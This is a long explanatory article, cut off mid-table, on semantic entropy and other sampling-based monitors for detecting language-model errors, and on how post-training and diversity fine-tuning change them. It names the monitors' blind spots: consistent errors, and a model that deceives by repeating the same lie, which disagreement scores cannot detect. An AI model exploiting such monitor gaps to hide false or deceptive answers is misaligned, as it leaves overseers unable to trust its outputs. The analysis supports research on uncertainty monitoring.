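# Diversity-promoting fine-tuning and the reliability of sampling-based uncertainty monitors

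## How does disagreement between sampled answers reveal uncertainty?

Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Sampling-based monitors try to tell the two apart without consulting any outside source. They draw several answers to the same question from the model, compare them, and treat disagreement as a sign that the model's answer is unreliable. The best-known score for that disagreement is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed in *Semantic Uncertainty*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gave it the form that most later work uses.

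The score depends on how much a model's answers vary, and training affects that variation. Some training makes answers more uniform, while diversity-promoting fine-tuning, a recent line of work, deliberately makes them more varied. Understanding how either affects a monitor requires knowing where the variation comes from.

### A distribution over answers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any question, and each reply is a single sample from it.

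A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature T, a positive number, before converting them to probabilities. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes the same operation as a remedy for overconfident classifiers. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they move to 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 to 67% and 33%. Near zero, the model gives its top choice every time, so a monitor has no differing answers to compare. Very high temperatures add variety but reduce accuracy. Kuhn and colleagues got their best error detection on trivia questions at an intermediate T of 0.5.

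Temperature only stretches or squeezes probabilities that training has already set. Training has several stages, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented all of them for one family of open models:

- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. A shorter "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and question answering, completes most of the base model. What follows is post-training.
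- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Its cross-entropy loss penalises the model for giving low probability to the tokens of the example.
- Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without that second model. It also generates no fresh answers along the way, as *Large Language Models* (2026) points out.
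- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, and rewards the attempts that an automatic check finds correct.

Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. None of these standard objectives has a term that rewards a model for varying its answers on questions it gets wrong. If disagreement still correlates with error after post-training, the correlation is a by-product.

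### Semantic entropy, step by step

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Computing it over the exact text of answers can overstate a model's uncertainty, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 1.36 bits over the three wordings but only 0.47 bits over the two meanings. The lower figure is a much better description of a model that gives the same answer 90% of the time. Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings, and a monitor estimates it in three steps.

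The monitor draws N answers to the same question. *SENECA* (2026) reports that methods of this family still typically use about ten, partly because generating and sorting the answers takes so much computation. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post by the Oxford group behind the method, estimates that the whole process takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer.

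Two answers belong to the same semantic cluster if each entails the other, given the question. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because "Ottawa, in Ontario" entails "Ottawa" but the reverse is not true. A small classifier trained to recognise entailment or a general-purpose language model can do the checking. The algorithm compares each answer in turn with one representative of every existing cluster, then adds it to the cluster it matches or starts a new one if it matches none. For ten answers, this usually takes far fewer comparisons than the 45 needed to check every pair.

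The grouping is usually right, but it can wrongly separate answers or wrongly merge them. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, their classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Farquhar and colleagues describe a false alarm that occurred because the algorithm separated "1998" from "1 October 1998". The Oxford group's post describes a case where it merged "brain" with "central nervous system", although the question depended on the difference between them.

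**Compute the entropy.** With p(C) for the probability of cluster C, the score is

SE = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C),

summed over all clusters. It is 0 bits when every answer lands in one cluster. With ten samples it can go no higher than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which happens when all ten differ in meaning.

There are two ways to estimate p(C). The counting version, called discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each cluster. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works on commercial models whose internals are hidden. The weighted version adjusts the model's probability for each sampled answer for length, adds up the adjusted probabilities in each cluster, and rescales the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions detect errors about equally well.

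The counting version underestimates disagreement on average, because small samples miss rarer meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* by comparing ten-sample counts with a weighted estimate from a hundred samples. If a model departs from its usual answer 5% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 60% of runs, so a score of zero doesn't show that the model always gives the same answer. McCabe and colleagues propose a correction that draws on ecology, where biologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen exactly once. But if all ten answers agree, no meaning has appeared exactly once, and the ecological formula leaves the count of meanings at one.

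Token entropy differs from semantic entropy. It applies the entropy formula to the model's next-token probabilities at each position in an answer, and the usual score is the average over that answer. This requires access to the probabilities but no repeated sampling. However, token entropy mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. A model that is evenly split between opening with "Ottawa" and opening with "It's Ottawa" has one bit of token entropy at the first position but zero semantic entropy, because both answers mean the same thing.

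### Ten answers about Canada

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) explains the method with the question "What is the capital of Canada?" Here are three sets of ten answers a model might give, scored with the counting version.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic clusters | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
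| 10 Ottawa | 1 | 0 bits | right |
| 4 Toronto, 3 Montreal, 3 Ottawa | 3 | 1.57 bits | wrong |
| 10 Toronto | 1 | 0 bits | wrong |

The mixed set scores 1.57 bits, which is 0.4 × 1.32 for Toronto plus 0.3 × 1.74 for each of the other two cities. A monitor with a threshold of one bit, for example, would flag it. Ten answers of Toronto score the same as ten answers of Ottawa, so no threshold can separate them.

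The mixed set is a case of confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use this word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct variant of a protein and sometimes an incorrect one.

Ten answers of "Toronto" could be a consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats in nearly every sample, perhaps because its training data contained a common misconception. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if the model's most probable answer and 15 more sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same. When Li and colleagues ran LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, ten times on questions from SQuAD, a set built from Wikipedia passages, the model gave identical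 outputs for about 12% of its wrong answers. That figure excludes errors that kept their meaning but changed their wording. Using a larger model doesn't seem to reduce consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much less common as models grew, while consistent ones held steady or rose slightly.

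Ten answers of "Toronto" could also be deception, where a model gives a false answer although it could give the true one, because something in its training or instructions favours the falsehood. Semantic entropy could not distinguish this from an honest misconception, at least if the model tells the same lie each time. Whether models do so is an empirical matter. Kuhn and colleagues wrote that their method does not protect against deception. Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only confabulations, and set aside consistent errors and lies told in pursuit of a reward as different mechanisms with similar symptoms.

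### The early evidence

The idea that agreement signals correctness predates semantic entropy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tried to improve accuracy by having models work through each problem up to 40 times and choosing the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also noticed that the share of samples giving the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty. The method needed no clustering by meaning because final answers to mathematics problems are easy to compare.

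Long passages are harder to compare, since two biographies of the same person may agree on some facts and clash on others. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) therefore score one sentence at a time. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, drew 20 further passages for each, and measured how well the new passages supported every sentence of the original. They tried five ways of measuring support, from word counts to an entailment classifier. Asking a language model whether each new passage supports the sentence worked best. It reached 93.4 on a precision-recall score where random guessing gets 73.0, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. The best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities was 87.5.

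Most later work instead reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three wrong answers have semantic entropies of 1.57, 0.88 and 0 bits, and four right answers have 0, 0, 0 and 0.47. The first two wrong answers each score higher than all four right ones, which gives 8 points. The third, a consistent error at 0 bits, ties with three right answers and scores below the fourth, so it adds only 1.5 points and accounts for the entire shortfall from a perfect score. With twelve pairs in total, the AUROC is 9.5/12, or 0.79.

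Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on pretrained OPT models without fine-tuning them. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers contained 3.9 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

The 2024 study in *Nature* was much broader. Farquhar and colleagues drew 400 test questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and simple maths word problems. They withheld the supporting passages that some sets provide, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. They tested three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy and one at temperature 0.1 to mark right or wrong.

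Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 pairings of model and question set. Entropy over wordings, without clustering answers by meaning, reached 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687. The advantage of semantic entropy held across model families and sizes, where its averages were between 0.78 and 0.81.

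In this study, the researchers scored the detector against all wrong answers, including consistent errors that it cannot catch. The score of 0.790 therefore understates how well it finds confabulations, and it depends on how common confabulations were in those models. All six models had already been through instruction or chat tuning. Together with the OPT results, this shows that the signal can exist both before and after post-training. It does not show whether or how post-training changed the signal, because the two studies used different models, questions and scoring.

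Tan and colleagues later separated the two types of error. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on wrong answers that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Part of this gap is built into the test, since they selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of disagreement. A detector can do worse than chance on these errors because right answers vary a little, which makes them look more suspect than errors that never vary.

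### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score ranks answers, but not how likely a given answer is to be right. Estimating that likelihood requires a calibrated score. Semantic entropy is measured in bits, so it can't be used directly as a probability, but the share of samples in the largest cluster can. If eight of ten samples agree, we can treat that as 80% confidence and check whether such answers are right 80% of the time.

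The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total.

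A confidence score can easily rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right, and its confidence is the share of samples that agree. All ten samples agree on each question it gets right, and eight of ten agree on a wrong answer to each of the others. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Yet the model is never right when its confidence is 80%, and the ECE is 0.4. Conversely, a score that assigns 50% to every answer from this model has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about this degenerate case.

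AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that any rescaling that preserves this order leaves AUROC unchanged. With unlimited samples, training that makes a model more uniform would therefore do little harm to a monitor, so long as wrong answers stayed somewhat more varied than right ones. With ten samples, small differences become ties. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, all ten samples will repeat it in about 3% of runs. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, they will all repeat it in about 90% of runs, so most such errors will have a disagreement score of zero, like the right answers.

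Everything the monitor measures therefore depends on the probabilities from which answers are sampled, and post-training can change these. How do such changes affect the uncertainty signal?

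## When does disagreement track whether an answer is right?

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ. Its formula doesn't tie that to error, so any link between the two has to come from training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose that the pretraining loss pushes a model towards giving its most common answer about as often as that answer is right. They also predict where this match can fail, including after preference training and when the model reasons step by step.

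### Confidence over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues start with a collapsing function, B, which takes a question and an answer and assigns the answer to one of a finite set of classes based on its meaning. These classes are the same as semantic clusters. For most mathematics answers, they implemented B by extracting the final result with pattern matching. For trivia, they prompted a language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to shorten each answer and decide which short forms were equivalent.

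Let p(z) be the probability that the model answers a given question with the text z. The probability of a meaning k is then

π(k) = Σ p(z), summed over all texts z with B(z) = k.

The model's semantic confidence is the largest π(k), estimated as the share of samples in the largest cluster. Semantic accuracy is 1 if the most probable meaning matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, among the questions at each confidence level, its average accuracy equals that confidence.

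Whether disagreement tracks correctness depends on B as well as on the model. If B merges two answers that differ in a way that matters, the model will look more confident than it is.

Semantic entropy usually falls as semantic confidence rises, but two questions with the same confidence can have different entropies. If 60% of the sampled answers share one meaning and the other 40% share another, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the other 40% are split evenly among four meanings, the entropy is 1.77 bits, although the confidence is still 60%. Calibration concerns only the confidence, that is, whether answers with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time.

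How well a calibrated model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on how widely that confidence varies between questions. If the model is 95% confident on half of its questions and 40% confident on the rest, its confidence has an AUROC of 0.81.

### Why imitation can produce calibration

Pretraining and SFT both minimise cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −log p(y), where y is the reference text. Nakkiran and colleagues ask what happens if a model that minimises this loss is miscalibrated, for example if it has 70% semantic confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right.

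A simple adjustment improves this model. It multiplies the probability of every text that expresses the model's leading answer by 0.64, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. Confidence falls from 70% to 60%, but the relative frequency of different wordings for the same answer does not change. On the 60% of questions where the leading answer is right, the reference loses probability and the loss rises by 0.154 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). On the other 40%, the reference gains probability and the loss falls by 0.288 nats. The average loss falls by about 0.023 nats per question.

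The paper's Theorem 7 generalises the example. It covers every rule that raises or lowers the probability of the leading meaning by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. Each rule assigns every confidence level a number τ between −1 and 1, multiplies the probability of every text with the leading meaning by e^τ, and then rescales. In the example, τ is −0.44. A model is "locally loss-optimal" if no such rule would lower its average loss. By the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal. The proof works for any collapsing function and any set of questions, and a more general version shows that models close to meeting one condition are close to meeting the other.

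The theorem does not show that training reaches this state, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily have learned. This is weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible one, and earlier theoretical work on neural networks partially supports it. It also fits a difference in how language models and image classifiers are trained. Language model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate, so they often keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise, and their models are sometimes badly overconfident.

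Strictly, the argument also requires that the model be tested on the same distribution of questions and answers it was trained on. The researchers assume that pretraining data are broad enough for models to behave as if this were true.

### The model must be able to predict its own answer

Lowering the probability of a whole answer is complicated because a language model generates one token at a time. To give "Toronto" less often, it has to change the probabilities of first tokens, and some first tokens can begin several different answers.

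Suppose that the leading answer is "Toronto" and that g is the probability that the finished answer will mean Toronto, given the text so far and a candidate next token. If that token had probability a before the adjustment, its new probability is proportional to

a × (1 + (e^τ − 1) × g).

With the factor of 0.64 from the example, the multiplier is 0.64 for the token "Toronto", where g is 1, and 1 for "Montreal", where g is 0. For "It's", which leads to Toronto 70% of the time, it is 0.75. After rescaling, "Toronto" becomes less likely, "Montreal" becomes more likely, and the probability of "It's" stays the same. The model must make the remaining adjustment at the next token.

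Theorem 10 in the paper shows that if the model has g available at each step, a small circuit on top of the model can compute the adjusted probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb. A model trained with cross-entropy should be semantically calibrated on familiar kinds of questions if it can predict, from the question alone, how often its answers will have each meaning, even if it doesn't know which meaning is right.

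A model can plausibly do this for a trivia question. It's much less plausible for a long calculation, where the model may be unable to predict its final answer until it has written out the steps, which is also why writing them out helps.

A direct test of the rule used five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each was adapted with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The adapted model had to give the original model's final answers to GSM8K problems immediately, in the same proportions. The better it did this, the better calibrated the original model was. The match was worst in the step-by-step cases and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences, and these cases also had high calibration error. The test has only 15 data points, from one model family and one set of questions, but it predicts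 calibration without using the correct answers, so it is a fairly demanding check on the theory.

### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues' main experiment covered base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions its creators chose to be difficult for OpenAI's models. Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for the mathematics sets only, a chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing before answering.

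The researchers drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, found the largest cluster, and checked whether its answer was right. They used up to 10,000 questions from each set and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids hard boundaries between bins. They ran more than 650 evaluations.

| Model and answer style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
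| Base, word or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | No | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, word or sentence | No | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at every size, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can therefore have a useful disagreement signal, provided its answers vary widely on the many questions it gets wrong.

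The instruction-tuned models had been through different mixtures of training, so comparing them with base models doesn't show which stage worsened calibration. A smaller but more informative comparison within one lineage tested Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version called Zephyr trained with SFT, and a further version trained with SFT and then DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is what we would expect from the theory, but a single lineage of 7-billion-parameter models can't establish that SFT never harms calibration or that DPO always harms it this much. *BaseCal* (2026) cites three other studies as evidence that post-training can make models systematically overconfident.

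RLVR, which rewards correct answers, shows the reason for the difference most clearly. Suppose that, over many similar questions, one candidate answer is right 60% of the time and another is right 40% of the time. Cross-entropy loss is lowest if the model gives them 60% and 40% of the time. But sampling in those proportions earns a reward on only 52% of attempts, while always giving the first answer earns one on 60%. Maximising reward therefore favours giving the same answer every time, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time. DPO has a different formula, but matching the true probabilities doesn't minimise its loss either, so Theorem 7 doesn't apply.

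### When reasoning produces too much disagreement

With chain-of-thought, base models were underconfident on GSM8K, whereas the usual worry is overconfidence. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of samples agreed on it. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 end in assorted mistakes, the semantic confidence is 60%. If the majority answer is right on nearly every problem like this, the model is heavily underconfident, because its samples disagree more than the accuracy of the majority answer warrants.

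Whether this is a fault depends on which answer the user receives. The disagreement is a false alarm for someone who takes the majority answer, but a fair warning for someone who takes one random sample, which has a 40% chance of being wrong. This distinction matters for any training that makes answers more varied, because such training can make individual answers wrong more often without changing the majority answer.

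Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, report more encouraging results for reasoning in long answers. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of mostly scientific questions, with ten samples per prompt. Across the instruction-tuned and reasoning models, the share of samples that reached the same conclusion was well calibrated, meaning that it closely matched how often that conclusion was correct. The models' stated confidence and two scores based on token probabilities were not well calibrated.

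The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On Müller and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so their samples could split only two ways, whereas open-ended mathematics allows any number of wrong answers. One of the study's main measures was the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if accuracy were always 20 percentage points above confidence. Such a model would be badly calibrated in Nakkiran and colleagues' sense, but a monitor could still use disagreement among its samples to rank answers.

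Müller and colleagues also found that token probabilities differed from samples. When they asked for a single letter instead of a long answer, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all of their probability on one option, whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability more widely.

### What the theory implies for diversity training

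Applied to diversity-promoting objectives, Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests that how a method adds variety matters more than how much it adds. This is an inference, since they did not study such objectives.

SFT can use several reference answers to each question. If the references are ten wordings of "Ottawa", a model that fits them well will spread its probability over the wordings while staying confident in the meaning. If six references have one meaning and four have another, the loss-minimising model will give the first meaning 60% of the time and the second 40%. Cross-entropy training may therefore keep a model calibrated to its data, but this is useful only to the extent that the data are accurate. If most of the people who wrote the references shared a misconception, the model would become confident in it and would still appear well calibrated when checked against those references.

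An entropy bonus, which directly rewards a model for spreading out its probability, does not in general make the model give each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right. Suppose training maximises the expected reward plus β times the entropy in nats. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's chance of being right. For two answers with chances of 60% and 40%, the model gives the first one 88% of the time if β is 0.1, 60% if β is 0.5, and 55% if β is 1. The match at 0.5 is a coincidence, because with the same β and chances of 90% and 10%, the model gives the better answer 83% of the time.

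The idealised bonus preserves the order in this case, since the answer with a 90% chance of being right still gets more probability than the one with a 60% chance. A monitor with enough samples could rank the two questions correctly, though its threshold would need resetting. Rewards for differences between samples give even less assurance that disagreement will track correctness. If a reward is given for any disagreement, whether or not the model would otherwise have got the question right, it can teach the model to vary its answers on easy questions too. The theory doesn't rule out a good result from such a method, but only testing could provide evidence of one.

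### Errors that sampling cannot expose

Any score that a monitor computes from repeated answers to one prompt depends only on how likely the model is to give each answer. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, as with the ten answers of "Toronto", it doesn't help to draw a thousand samples instead of ten or to replace semantic entropy with another measure of disagreement. More samples help only if the model sometimes varies its answer, and does so more often when its usual answer is wrong than when it is right.

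Calibration limits how common these errors are, but it can't identify them. If a perfectly calibrated model has 98% confidence on each of 1,000 questions, it will be wrong on about 20. Ten samples on any one question have an 82% chance of all giving the leading answer, so about 16 of the 20 errors will have zero entropy, as will about 800 right answers. Within this zero-entropy group, disagreement doesn't show which answers are wrong.

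Calibration is also an average over a particular set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions, because its questions do not resemble the distribution the theory assumes. A model can be calibrated on general trivia and still be confidently wrong about most questions in a narrower set. The theory does not establish how often all samples fall into one cluster after ordinary post-training, so this has to be measured.

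Ignorance is not the only source of confident errors. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for cases where a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it can give the right one. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, in three stages:

- To find out what each model knew, they drew six short answers to every question and kept the questions on which all six matched the reference. This left about two-thirds of TriviaQA and one-third of Natural Questions.
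- They asked the same questions again after an ordinary-looking preamble, such as a request for help with a tricky question or an instruction to be accurate. In an initial test with base models and several styles of preamble, between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong. Llama-3.1-8B changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.
- They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

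Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers counted as certain, depending on the model, question set and measure. By semantic entropy, the share for Mistral's base model was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions, compared with 23% and 31% for the instruction-tuned version. By first-token probability, the share rose from 18% in the base model to 22% in the instruction-tuned version on TriviaQA, but fell from 40% to 29% on Natural Questions.

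If the scores for right and wrong answers overlap, some errors will fall on the wrong side of any threshold, so these shares are not surprising on their own. The stronger evidence is that the same high-certainty errors tended to recur under different preambles. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of these errors as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. On Natural Questions, with semantic entropy as the measure of certainty, the average overlap was between 13% and 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random groups of errors of the same size. Methods that abstain when a model is uncertain did well on errors overall but much worse on high-certainty errors.

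The researchers selected questions that each model could answer correctly without the preamble, so varying the prompt could expose some errors that repeated sampling from one prompt misses. It won't help with a misconception that persists when the question is reworded. The researchers also induced the errors deliberately, so the study's percentages don't estimate how often confident errors arise in normal use.

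### Long answers and follow-on errors

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, makes a broader argument about detectors that use only the model's own probabilities. It compares a model M with a stronger reference model O, which the paper calls an oracle. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x).

If x is drawn from M, the average of δ² splits into two parts:

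E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ].

The first part is the square of the average disagreement. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the cross-entropy between the two models minus M's entropy. The second part, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is the variance of the disagreement across tokens. The first part therefore depends partly on M's entropy, while no component of the variance can be computed from M alone.

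The algebra is correct, but it does not fully support Chakrabarti's description of such detectors as "blind", because one quantity can predict another well without appearing in its formula. In Chakrabarti's data, the model's entropy and the risk rise together at the first unsupported claim in an answer. The rise in entropy then halves in under one token, while the rise in risk takes three to five tokens to halve.

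Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy directly on long factual answers about 401 topics, written by Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. For each claim, an entailment classifier sorted 25 other answers to the same prompt by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and semantic entropy was the entropy over these three groups. Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it.

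There were 10,900 follow-on claims and 2,858 first errors. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the follow-on claims than on the first errors. It fell from 0.365 to 0.264 nats for the smallest model and from 0.255 to 0.167 for the largest. A monitor with a fixed threshold would therefore tend to flag the start of a run of errors more readily than the rest of it.

That doesn't necessarily mean the model would repeat the follow-on claims consistently. The 25 comparison answers started afresh from the prompt, and many may never have mentioned the detail in question. If all 25 neither support nor contradict a claim, they form one group and the entropy is zero, just as if all 25 had agreed with it. Follow-on errors may often be invented details that the other answers don't mention. A score that counts lack of support as suspicious, as SelfCheckGPT does, could rate them quite differently.

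The test also compared false claims only with other false claims. If semantic entropy falls just as much for true claims later in a passage, its ability to tell true claims from false ones might not suffer. Chakrabarti does not claim to outperform existing detectors and leaves a direct comparison to later work.

Chakrabarti concludes that detectors need a reference from outside the model, and the case for this is strongest where errors are fully consistent. A second model can serve as that reference if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. To use this difference, they trained probes on a second model's activations, and the probes caught many errors that repeated sampling from the first model could not.

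## What does ordinary post-training do to semantic entropy?

Post-training usually makes a model's answers to a question more alike, which lowers semantic entropy. The size of the drop varies greatly between models. The drop may or may not harm error detection, because training can reduce the variety among right answers, wrong ones or both.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training made the match much worse. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts.

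### Why preference training narrows answers

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) trace the narrowing to the training objective. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood after SFT:

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

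The reward comes from human comparisons. Under the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers answer y to its rival, then y's reward is higher by log(p / (1 − p)). Putting this into the optimum gives Slocum and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 for two competing answers:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β).

The exponent 1/β reduces semantic entropy by amplifying the raters' preferences. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds of those preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer, 20% prefer the other, and the reference model is equally likely to give either. At β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. The optimal model, which is the same for DPO, gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

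If raters split exactly evenly, the formula leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, but even a slight preference can shift them a lot. With a 55/45 split, the optimal model gives the preferred answer 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 0.01.

This is a problem for a monitor because p measures what raters prefer, which may not be true. If raters don't check the capital of Canada and lean towards "Toronto" because it sounds familiar, training will sharpen the model's distribution towards that answer just as it would towards "Ottawa". *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) similarly concludes that, for short factual answers, the same sharpening produces both confident right answers and confident wrong ones.

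Real training runs stop well short of the optimum. Zephyr's developers, for example, made a single pass over about 60,000 preference pairs. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if DPO continues. They point out that the DPO loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, however wide the gap already is. Slocum and colleagues' optimum is finite because their raters disagree. A pair with only one label contains no disagreement, so no finite gap minimizes its loss.

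Huang and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes and tested it on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many of them about obscure people and things. They counted an error as high-confidence if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The number of such errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, then fell to 2,137 after the tenth. Accuracy dropped from 47.6% to 42.9%. When they capped the gap that the loss could reward, there were only 1,559 high-confidence errors after the eighth pass. This is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism, but few developers would run DPO for so long.

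### Ten samples before and after

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, directly measured the effect of post-training on disagreement between sampled answers. For the main comparison, Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions at temperature 1. Liu used models compressed to 4 bits per weight and cut answers off at 40 tokens. Two answers went into the same cluster if at least 40% of the pairs of adjacent characters found in either answer appeared in both.

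| Model | Stage | Single-cluster rate | Average clusters in ten answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
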